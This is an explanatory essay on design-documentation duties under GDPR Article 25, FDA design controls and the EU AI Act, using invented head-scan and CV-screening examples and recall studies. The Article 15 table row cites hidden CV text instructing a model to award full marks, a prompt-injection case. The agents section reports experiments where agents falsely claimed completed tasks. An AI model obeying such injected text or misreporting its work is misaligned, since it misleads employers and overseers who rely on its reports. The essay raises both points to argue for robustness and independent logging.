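In *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* (2014), Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes tested an extreme reading of the draft GDPR, under which designers would embed the legal rules in a system's software. They argued that data protection law is badly suited to this because the rules depend on judgement. For example, whether a shop "needs" a customer's data to collect an unpaid invoice depends on how strong its claim is, whether the customer disputes the invoice and how long the shop has waited to collect it. A field marked "unpaid" does not record these facts. Koops and Leenes concluded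 that regulators should use privacy by design to encourage the right mindset among the people who build and run systems, and should not try to automate compliance.

The criticism of the extreme reading is right, but Article 25 does not require that reading. Organisational measures also count, so a shop could comply by sending difficult requests to a trained employee. Some rules are also simple enough to automate. The EDPB gives the example of an organisation that replaces manual deletion of former members' data with an automatic system, which is more reliable. A person still has to decide how long the organisation may keep the data, but the software can then enforce that limit every night. A mindset is also a poor basis for a legal duty, because a regulator cannot easily check whether a company has one.

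Almada's objection that designers become rule-makers also applies to the shop, whose designers have in effect written the rule "no erasure while an invoice is unpaid". A statute is also hard to change, but its wording is general enough for later courts to interpret differently, which they cannot do with code.

Almada (2023) gives a partial answer in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design*, pointing out that courts and regulators can review designers' decisions under Article 25 and compare them with guidelines, technical standards and certification schemes. The duty to keep reviewing a system also makes it harder to leave an outdated interpretation in place. Almada's longer article adds practical remedies, such as building software in modules that engineers can replace separately and keeping logs that help them trace a bad result to its source.

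However, outside review is less useful when it comes late. The Irish regulator issued its findings on the View As tokens more than seven years after Facebook introduced the uploader. If nobody complains about the shop's invoice rule and no data leak, the rule could last as long as the software does.

Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Jef Ausloos argued in *When Data Protection by Design and Data Subject Rights Clash* (2018) that a measure that protects people in one way can weaken their rights in another. They studied two organisations that tried to protect privacy by making data harder to link to individuals. Apple stored recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, under a random identifier instead of the customer's name. Transport for London tracked phones through Wi-Fi in Underground stations and scrambled each phone's identifier.

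The GDPR gives people a right to see the data an organisation holds about them, but the organisation can refuse if it cannot tell which data are theirs. Both designs made such refusals possible, even though the data were not truly anonymous. A voice can reveal the speaker, and someone who knows a few of a passenger's journeys may be able to pick out the rest. The passenger could therefore lose the right of access while an attacker might still identify them.

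Almada notes that minimisation can also deprive organisations of the data they need to detect discrimination. For instance, the company with the hiring tool cannot easily compare how often it shortlists men and women if it has deleted every record of applicants' sex.

This is a weakness in data protection by design as many organisations practise it, but less clearly in Article 25 itself, which covers all the data protection principles and people's rights as well as confidentiality. *Regulating AI by Design* therefore warns data protection officers not to suppress data purely for the sake of minimisation. Veale, Binns and Ausloos also wanted to keep the approach, and suggested building parallel systems through which people could exercise their rights, for example by volunteering information that identifies their data. They also wanted controllers to explain these trade-offs in their impact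 assessments and to the people affected. This would make the assessment a much better design record than the law now requires.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, responds to the worry about hardcoding by distinguishing software that only enforces a rule from what she calls legal protection by design. *Legal Protection by Design: Objections and Refutations* (2011) sets three conditions for legal protection by design: the rule in the technology must be compatible with enacted law, people must be able to resist it, and they must be able to contest it in court.

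If the shop's software sends only an automatic refusal, it fails at least the last two. To meet them, it would have to show the customer that the unpaid invoice was the reason, pass a disputed case to an employee who could overrule the refusal, and keep a record that a judge could examine. The designers would still be interpreting the law, but a customer could find out their interpretation and challenge it.

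This costs more than automatic refusal, since the shop has to pay someone to hear objections. It also doesn't suit every safeguard. Some kinds of encryption protect people because no employee can override them, and a thief could exploit an override meant for customers with good arguments.

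## Design controls for medical devices in the United States

The company that wrote the dental clinic's booking software has no duties under Article 25. But if it sold software in the United States that finds cavities on X-rays, it would have to plan, test and document the design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has required this since 1997 under rules called design controls.

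### Why the FDA added them

The FDA's first manufacturing rules for devices, from 1978, covered how companies made a device but not how they designed it. A manufacturer could follow all of the rules and still produce a device with a dangerous design. Congress gave the FDA explicit power over design in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990.

The FDA introduced design controls in its *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), citing evidence from recalls. The agency attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 to design errors. A later FDA study, covering fiscal years 1983 to 1991, found that design errors caused more than 90% of software-related device failures. Usually the company had not validated the software before routine production.

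The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had reached the same 44% a few months before the FDA. Its report, *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), used FDA records for the overlapping fiscal years 1983 to 1988. The FDA normally recorded a separate recall for every model, so it counted 110 recalls when a company withdrew 110 models of a catheter on one day. GAO merged recalls of the same type of device for the same problem on the same date, which reduced 3,127 records to 1,635 recalls. FDA analysts had read most manufacturers' accounts of what went wrong and assigned each to one of nine causes. They attributed 715 of the 1,635 recalls to design.

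The figure is rough because nobody had checked whether two analysts would classify the same recall the same way. The FDA judged serious harm to be unlikely or remote in 97% of the recalls. The other 48 included a 1987 recall of five radiotherapy machines whose software could give patients fatal overdoses.

The FDA's definition of a design problem covered devices that met their approved specifications and had no manufacturing fault but still did not work as intended. The hoist that lifted too much because its engineers had misread "load" would fit this definition.

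### Following one requirement through the process

Suppose a company is developing software that reads head scans in emergency departments and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. The company and the numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow the 1996 rule.

The company starts with a *plan* that sets out the design work and who is responsible for it. The rule does not cover earlier research, such as trying out different kinds of model.

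*Design inputs* are the requirements the device must meet. Radiologists want to see bleeds sooner, and the team at first writes only "detect bleeding". A radiologist asks whether old bleeds count. The rule requires a way to resolve ambiguous requirements, so the team replaces this one with a more exact version: the software must flag at least 90% of scans that show a fresh bleed of 1 ml or more, on every supported make of scanner. A designated person signs and dates the new requirement.

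*Design outputs* are what the team produces to meet the inputs, described precisely enough for someone to check that they do. They include version 1.0 of the model, the score above which it flags a scan, the list of supported scanners and the instructions for users.

*Verification* checks the outputs against the inputs. The company does this with a test, since the rule does not require a mathematical proof. The software flags 940 of 1,000 stored scans that show bleeds, or 94%, and seems to pass.

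The results then go to a *design review*. Under the 1996 rule, every review had to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. That reviewer notices that 900 of the 1,000 scans came from one make of scanner. The software flagged 860 of those (96%) but only 80 of the 100 from the second make, so it fails the requirement after all. The team retrains the model with more scans from the second make. Version 1.1 flags 279 of 300 new scans from that make (93%) and does as well as before on the first.

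For *validation*, the company has to test production versions of the device in real or simulated use to check whether it meets its users' needs. At three hospitals, version 1.1 meets its specification and flags 56 of 60 bleeds. But it is almost useless because the hospitals' lists refresh only every half hour, so radiologists open the flagged scans just two minutes sooner than before. The company adds an immediate alert, assesses the risk that false alarms will distract staff, and repeats the trial. Radiologists now open the scans 20 minutes sooner.

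*Design transfer* turns the finished design into production specifications. For software, this mostly means making sure every hospital receives the version that passed the tests.

The company must document, verify or validate, review and approve *design changes* before implementing them. This applies to the retrained model, the new alert and any update after release. The company does not have to record every idea it tried before it approved the inputs.

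The *design history file* contains these records or lists where to find them. It must show that the company followed its plan and the rule. The FDA also expected such records to help companies investigate failures and avoid repeating mistakes. An engineer who joined the company five years later could look up the 80% result and see what the team did about it.

The file might not record why the team chose 90% instead of 95%. The 1996 rule did not expressly require reasons for choosing one design over another, whereas the EU AI Act requires technical documentation to include the rationale for key design choices.

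Manufacturers who commented on the draft rule worried that inspectors without the right training would second-guess their designs. The FDA replied that inspectors would examine the company's process, not use design controls to decide whether a device was safe or effective. A well-documented design can therefore still be a poor one. But the FDA also said that a company breaks the rule if its design inputs fail to address the device's intended use, and an inspector cannot check that without considering the design itself.

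### What changed in February 2026

On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation replaced most of the 1996 text with a reference to ISO 13485, an international standard for medical device manufacturers. Many other countries already used the standard, so companies that sold abroad had been following two similar sets of rules. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimated that the change would save about $532 million a year after costs.

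Design controls are now in the standard's clause on design and development. They still apply to all medium-risk and high-risk devices, and to low-risk devices automated with software. The regulation has replaced the "design history file" with the "design and development file", which for most companies is probably little more than a change of name. The new file must contain or refer to the records needed to show compliance with the design requirements, including the plan and the procedures.

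The new text no longer explicitly requires an independent person at each design review. The standard asks for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, and the FDA lets manufacturers choose them. The FDA still describes independent review as an important contribution, but a company in a hurry could now hold the review without an outsider. In the invented example, the outsider noticed the problem with the second scanner.

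FDA inspectors may now read internal audits, supplier audits and management review reports, which the old rule shielded, according to the agency's *Quality Management System Regulation* Q&A page. This could give companies a reason to write less candid audits, although the FDA points out that regulators in other countries already receive these audits. The law firm King & Spalding reports that inspectors now choose what to examine based on each company's risks. Design and development is one of the six main areas they can examine, and change control is another.

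ISO 13485 has a different legal role in the United States from that of a harmonised standard in the EU. The FDA requires manufacturers to follow it, but a certificate does not exempt them from FDA inspection. If ISO revises the standard, the new version will not bind American manufacturers unless the FDA amends its regulation.

### Permission for changes that have not happened yet

For some changes to a device, a company must submit a new application to the FDA as well as record the change in its own file. Repeated applications would be awkward for AI companies, which may want to retrain a model several times a year. A predetermined change control plan lets a company describe future changes in its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that, once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company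 can make those changes without applying again.

The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The company with the head-scan software might write:

- **Modifications:** We will retrain the model to support new makes of scanner. We will not change the condition it detects or the patients it is for.
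- **Method:** We will test each update on at least 300 new scans with bleeds from the new make, and release it only if it flags at least 90% of them.
- **Impact:** Retraining could make the software worse on older scanners. We will retest every supported make and cancel the update if any result falls below 90%.

Under this plan, the manufacturer could release an update that flagged 276 of 300 bleeds (92%) but not one that flagged 264 (88%). Software that also looked for strokes would need a separate application, however well it performed.

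An inspector typically reads the design history file after the company has made its choices. With the plan, the FDA reads the company's reasoning before the new model exists, and the plan then limits what the company may release. The weakness is that the FDA does not review each update in advance. If all 300 test scans came from one hospital, the update could meet the plan's criteria and still perform badly at other hospitals, unless the plan specified where the scans had to come from.

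The FDA issued its current final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The December 2024 version was also final, although *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls it "initial guidance". In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. FDA guidance contains recommendations, and a company may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

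### What recalls show about AI-enabled devices

Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the cleared devices are for radiology. Clearance does not require a prospective trial on patients. Design controls do require validation, but a company can often validate a device with stored scans or simulated use.

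*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies.

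Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%:

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a reported clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without a clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information about a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
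| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The first three rows suggest that clinical studies make a large difference, but the last two are a reason for caution. A scanner with built-in AI can also fail because of a loose cable or an overheating part. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics, the hazard of recall for devices with missing study information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers used a looser test, an 80% probability that the hazard was higher, to conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls.

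Lee and colleagues found a clearer association, but they did not adjust for whether a device included hardware. Ren and colleagues did not adjust for whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. The two studies draw on largely the same FDA list, so they are not independent confirmations.

"Clinical study" is also a loose term. Windecker, Baj, Shiri and colleagues examined the same 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Of the 13 recalled devices with a reported study, only four came with details of the study's design.

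The causes of recalls are just as hard to interpret. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) analyses 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices. Software design accounted for 42% and device design for another 8%, while companies were still investigating 23%. Comparing this 50% with the 44% from the 1980s does not show that design controls achieved nothing, because the categories are different and software faults are nearly always design faults, since every copy is identical.

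The share of recalls caused by design errors also does not show whether design controls work. Suppose that design errors once caused 44 of every 100 recalls. If design controls halved those recalls and better factories halved the rest, design errors would cause 22 of 50, which is still 44%. An FDA review (2014) found that annual recalls rose by 97% between fiscal years 2003 and 2012, with design and software still among the most frequent causes. The increase does not show that devices became less safe, because the number of devices and companies' willingness to report problems also changed. Good records may even lead to more recalls by helping companies find their own mistakes.

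None of these studies compares devices designed under the controls with similar devices designed without them. Every AI-enabled device is automated with software, so the controls cover them all. The exempt low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, are too simple to serve as a comparison. The researchers also did not examine the design files, which companies do not normally publish. Lee and colleagues took each device's validation status from the FDA's public summaries. Their results support asking for more clinical evidence before clearance, but provide little evidence about the value of documenting a design.

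A more direct test would compare companies that inspectors had cited for poor design controls with similar companies that passed inspection, and follow both groups' devices for several years. This test would still be imperfect, because the FDA chooses whom to inspect partly by risk, and a cited company may improve its process before it designs its next device.

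## The EU AI Act's technical documentation for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the FDA's 1996 rule by requiring reasons for design choices. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must write technical documentation that explains its key choices and the trade-offs it made to comply with the law.

Providers do not have to prepare this documentation yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

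### From requirements to fines

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a CV-screening tool falls under Annex III however its maker describes the technology. Some providers can avoid the high-risk requirements by documenting why an Annex III system poses no significant risk. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly does.

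The requirements themselves are in Articles 9 to 15:

| Article | What the provider must do | Example for a CV-screening tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Find out whether the tool penalises career breaks |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check that the training CVs include enough older applicants |
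| 11, documentation | Show in writing that the system meets the requirements | Write the file that Annex IV describes |
| 12, logging | Make the system record events automatically | Store each score with the version that produced it |
| 13, transparency | Give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits | Tell employers how often it rejects qualified people |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, monitor and override the system | Let a recruiter reinstate a rejected applicant |
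| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Resist hidden text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks |

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design control, testing, data management and monitoring after sale. Unlike the technical documentation, which describes one product, these procedures describe how the company works.

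The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it must keep the automatic logs only for a period suited to the system's purpose, of at least six months. Someone who investigates a rejected application two years later may therefore find the company's reasons for its scoring method but no record of the applicant's score.

For most Annex III systems, including CV-screening tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, and nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the first sale. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has applied harmonised standards,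 and products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law.

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) that systems with safety implications tend to get an outside assessment, while those that affect fundamental rights mostly do not. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for outside assessment but did not get it. Manufacturers know their designs best, which is the usual argument for letting them assess their own systems, but they also have the most to lose from finding a fault just before launch.

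After the sale, a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, can demand the documentation and the training data, and in some cases the source code. Most breaches of a provider's duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and supplying misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%, according to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which have outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business but have fewer than 750 employees. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, this reduced the maximum fine for missing or inadequate documentation from €15 million to €3.6 million.

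### The duty to give reasons in Annex IV

*Annex IV*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists in nine points what the technical documentation must contain. The list is a minimum, but each item is required only as far as it applies to the system. Much of the required information describes the system, including its software versions, its architecture and the origin of its training data. The annex also requires test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the system will be used.

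Point 2(b) is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to justify a design. In the wording of the European Commission's *Annex 4*, it covers:

- the key design choices, with their "rationale and assumptions", including assumptions about the people the system will assess
- what the system optimises for, and how much its different parameters matter
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to comply with the requirements.

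The Act does not define a "key" choice. A sensible test would be whether a different choice would have changed who gets hurt, or how often. Point 2(b) does not expressly require a list of rejected designs, though it is hard to explain a trade-off without naming what the provider gave up.

The question about optimisation may be the most revealing. A tool trained on past hiring decisions probably optimises for agreement with past recruiters, not for how well candidates would do the job. A provider may first notice this when it has to write it down.

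The provider also has to keep its marketing consistent with the technical documentation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of "intended purpose", which includes what the provider states in sales and promotional materials. If the company advertises the tool for every kind of job but has tested it only on office jobs, the documentation doesn't cover all the advertised uses. Charter's advertisements for Viper had the same fault, but no such rule applied to them.

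### An entry for a CV-screening tool

Suppose the company with the hiring tool has to decide what score a CV needs for the tool to shortlist it. The company and all the numbers are invented, and the Act does not require providers to publish their technical documentation.

The team takes 2,000 past applications and asks experienced recruiters to judge, from CVs without names, who was qualified. They find 400 qualified applicants, 250 men and 150 women. The team then tries two thresholds on a scale of 0 to 100:

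| Result | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified men rejected | 25 of 250 (10%) | 15 of 250 (6%) |
| Qualified women rejected | 30 of 150 (20%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 400 of 1,600 (25%) |
| CVs for recruiters to read | 505 | 773 |
| Applications sorted correctly | 1,785 of 2,000 (89%) | 1,573 of 2,000 (79%) |

A threshold of 60 is clearly more accurate than 50, but it rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures defined in advance, and the team had decided beforehand that the two rejection rates should differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The gap is 10 points at 60 and 2 points at 50, so the company chooses 50.

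A weak entry in the technical documentation might read:

> We set the shortlisting threshold to achieve the best balance between accuracy and fairness, in line with industry practice. Extensive testing confirmed that the system performs well for all groups.

Every word of this could be true, but it would fit a threshold of 60 just as well. A more useful entry might read:

> Version 2.3 shortlists CVs that score 50 or more. We chose this threshold to avoid rejecting qualified applicants. On test set 14 (2,000 applications for office jobs in Germany and Austria), it rejected 6% of qualified men (15 of 250) and 8% of qualified women (12 of 150). A threshold of 60 rejected 10% of qualified men (25) and 20% of qualified women (30). On 3 March 2027, before the test, we set a limit of 3 percentage points on the difference between the rates for men and women. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50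 reduces accuracy from 89% to 79% and gives recruiters 268 more CVs to read per 2,000 applications. We rejected separate thresholds for women and men, since two applicants with the same score would then get different results because of their sex. We assume that the recruiters who judged the CVs were right about who was qualified. If they undervalued people with career breaks, we would not see this in our figures. We have not tested the tool on manual jobs.

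An authority could run version 2.3 on test set 14 and count the rejections, ask for the dated document that set the 3-point limit, and check whether the instructions warn employers about manual jobs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides such checks into controls, which examine documents and processes, and tests, which measure how the system behaves. The weak entry might pass a control that only checks whether the company has explained its threshold, but it contains nothing that a tester could measure.

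The better entry also makes the company's mistakes easier to find. With only 150 qualified women in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point gap runs from about 3 points in women's favour to 7 points against them, so the test does not show that the true gap is within the company's limit. If the true gap is 2 points, confirming that it is within the limit would take roughly 5,000 qualified applicants of each sex.

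Another weakness is that employers may be able to change the threshold. If the product has a slider, an employer with too many CVs to read could move it to 60 and bring back the 10-point gap. The company would have to restrict the slider or at least put the figures for 60 in the instructions.

The Act does not set a permitted difference, so the company chose 3 points itself. A court could still decide that the tool discriminates unlawfully.

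The team could compare women and men because the GDPR does not give data about sex special protection. A similar test for ethnic bias is legally harder because data about ethnicity do have that protection. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the 2026 amendments, allows providers to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must protect the data, delete them afterwards and record why they needed them. This partly answers Almada's worry that data minimisation prevents organisations from checking for discrimination.

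### The amendments of July 2026

Under the amended Article 113, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

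A system that first goes on the market before the new date that applies to it is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. The exception is a system intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without an Annex IV file.

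This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. Suppose the company had launched with a threshold of 60 and discovered the 10-point gap in 2028. If lowering the threshold to fix the gap counted as a significant change, the product would become subject to the whole Act. The amendments do not specify whether a change like this is significant.

The amendments also extend simplified documentation, already available to small and medium-sized companies, to small mid-caps. Companies that choose it must use a form designed by the Commission, which outside assessors must accept. The form still has to cover everything in Annex IV, so the duty to give reasons remains, but the quality of those reasons will depend heavily on how the form asks for them. A box marked "trade-offs considered" would invite weak entries. Asking for the best rejected alternative and its error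 rates would draw out more specific reasons without taking much longer to answer.

The new Article 2(13) deals with products that already fall under strict safety laws. If the head-scan software from the FDA example were sold in the EU, it would come under both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act. Where such a product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act does, the Commission can limit the Act's corresponding requirements, including those on documentation, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. Article 2(13) applies only to products under Annex I, so the CV-screening tool could not benefit.

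The amendments exempt machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

### Who gives the requirements technical meaning

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a numerical threshold. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standardisation bodies, to write standards that put the Act's requirements into terms engineers can apply. Following these harmonised standards will be optional, but providers that do so will be presumed to comply, while others will have to show compliance in their own way. If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" that have the same effect.

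The standards are late, although more than 1,000 experts have contributed to them. Nannini and colleagues describe seven main drafts. Six cover quality management, risk management, data, bias, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness, and the seventh combines logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 only the quality management draft had been through public consultation, and the risk management draft alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC planned to finish by the end of 2026, partly by publishing six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful consultation vote. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

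The delay affects some manufacturers under Annex I whose product laws let them avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. The amended AI Act allows this only if they have also followed standards or common specifications covering all its own requirements. Until those exist, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

Companies cannot fill the gap with ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, although many already seek certification under it. Following the standard creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. Nannini and colleagues also argue that it has the wrong focus, because it addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risks to people outside it.

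Kaminski and Selbst criticise the whole arrangement, calling the Act a "legal exoskeleton" with binding duties and large fines on the outside and soft technical standards within. Providers want certainty, so the standards will probably become the law in practice, but nobody elected the people who write them. They find it "downright bizarre" to leave decisions about fundamental rights to standards bodies. They also fear that the standards could be weak or repeat the Act's vague language, and that American and Chinese influence on international standards could shape rules meant to express European values.

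Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge several safeguards in European standardisation. The process is more public than its American counterpart, and the Act calls for a balanced representation of interests. The Commission can reject a draft that does too little for fundamental rights. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and ordered the Commission to disclose the ones at issue. However, they doubt that the Commission would defend fundamental rights as firmly as a court.

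Standards also have practical benefits. They spare each company from inventing its own tests, and the European Union expects them to reduce differences in how national authorities apply the Act. A standard could specify how many people a bias test needs and how to report the uncertainty, which would have exposed the problem with 150 women in the sample. Engineers and statisticians are the right people to answer these technical questions.

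The criticism is more convincing for questions that are not technical, such as whether a 3-point difference between women and men is acceptable. But if the standard leaves the number open, the provider decides, at least until an authority or a court intervenes. A committee that publishes its drafts and answers objections is probably better placed to decide than the provider's product team. It would be better still for the Commission to set such limits itself, in common specifications that people could challenge politically.

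### Agents that change after the sale

A file written before the sale is most useful when the product stays the same. Suppose the company turns its CV-screening tool into an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps using other software. It now reads CVs, writes to applicants, books interviews and keeps notes on whom the recruiters choose to meet.

At one employer, recruiters rarely interview people with career breaks. After six months of notes, the agent scores such people lower. When the company reruns its original test, a fresh copy of the agent still rejects 12 of the 150 qualified women (8%), but a copy loaded with that employer's notes rejects 27 (18%). The figures in the technical documentation are now wrong for this customer, even though nobody has retrained the model or released an update.

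A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines it as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply this to three kinds of change:

- If the agent picks a tool from a documented list or looks up information, and the provider tested and assessed this behaviour beforehand, there is no substantial modification.
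- If the agent continues to train its model on data from customers, there may be one, unless the original assessment covered it.
- If the agent finds unexpected ways to combine its tools, or changes as its memory grows, the provider may be unable to tell whether it has crossed the line.

The second kind has a partial solution similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plans. If the provider's technical documentation describes future changes and their effects on performance, making those changes does not count as a substantial modification. This works for scheduled retraining but not for the notes on career breaks, because nobody planned their effect.

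Nannini and colleagues trace the difficulty to EU product law in general. Its test for modified software relies on a distinct event, such as a firmware update, that someone can compare with the original risk assessment. An agent's memory changes a little every day, so there may be no single event to assess.

The Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation up to date after the sale and to monitor how the system performs in use. The monitoring plan is part of the documentation. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first requirements apply. As of early 2026, it had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

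Nannini and colleagues recommend a practice close to version control. The provider should save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the results from the conformity assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. The company could run its 2,000 test applications every week with each employer's notes loaded, and switch off the notes wherever the gap exceeded 3 points. This would probably have caught the problem with career breaks.

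The test measures only scores, so it would miss an agent that had started sending interview invitations late to some applicants. The provider also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its work. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments in which agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed they had not, so the logs need to come from software the agent does not control.

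They conclude that providers cannot lawfully sell high-risk agents whose changes in behaviour are untraceable. They wrote in April 2026 and treated the requirements as already binding, but the July amendments delayed them, so the conclusion will matter for hiring agents from December 2027. This seems to be a correct reading of the Act, since a provider that cannot tell how its agent has changed cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements. But the conclusion applies only to untraceable changes, and better monitoring would reduce their number.

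### How the duty differs from Article 25 of the GDPR

The GDPR and the AI Act can both apply to the same CV-screening tool. The employer that uses it is a controller under the GDPR, and the company that makes it is the provider under the AI Act. The provider is also a controller if it trains the tool on real people's CVs for its own purposes.

| Question | Article 25 of the GDPR | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems |
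| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duty? | The controller | Mainly the provider |
| What does the law regulate? | The processing of personal data, including staff practices | The AI system, whether or not it uses personal data |
| When? | From the choice of means until processing ends | Before the system goes on the market, and then throughout its life |
| What must the organisation record? | Enough to demonstrate compliance, plus an impact assessment if the risk is likely to be high | The full Annex IV file, including reasons and trade-offs |
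| Who checks? | A data protection authority, often after a complaint or breach | The provider or an outside assessor before sale, and a market surveillance authority afterwards |
| What is the maximum fine for a large company? | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

*Regulating AI by Design* points out that the AI Act sets technical requirements for the system itself, while the GDPR lets the controller choose the measures. For now the difference is smaller than it sounds, because without harmonised standards a provider must also decide for itself what most of the requirements mean.

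The AI Act places duties on providers, but it also helps those that buy parts of their systems from other companies. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give, and since the 2026 amendments it can be fined for failing to do so. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. These rules don't help the dental clinic, because ordinary booking software is not a high-risk AI system.

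The GDPR offers stronger remedies to the people affected. A rejected applicant can complain to a data protection authority, take that authority to court, or sue the employer. Under the AI Act, as Kaminski and Selbst explain, the applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and may be entitled to an explanation of the decision, but the Act creates no right to sue the provider. It also does not entitle the applicant to see the Annex IV file. A public body that enforces equality law can obtain the file through the market surveillance authority if its work requires it, so an applicant who suspects that the threshold is unfair to women would have to persuade that body to request the file.

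## The EU AI Act's documentation duty for general-purpose models

The company with the CV-screening tool probably did not train the language model inside it. Most software firms license one from a large developer such as OpenAI or Google, so the developer made many of the choices that affect how the tool reads a CV. The AI Act has separate rules for these developers. These rules already apply, unlike the high-risk requirements.

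### A record without an intended purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. The same model might rank job applicants in one product and write bedtime stories in another.

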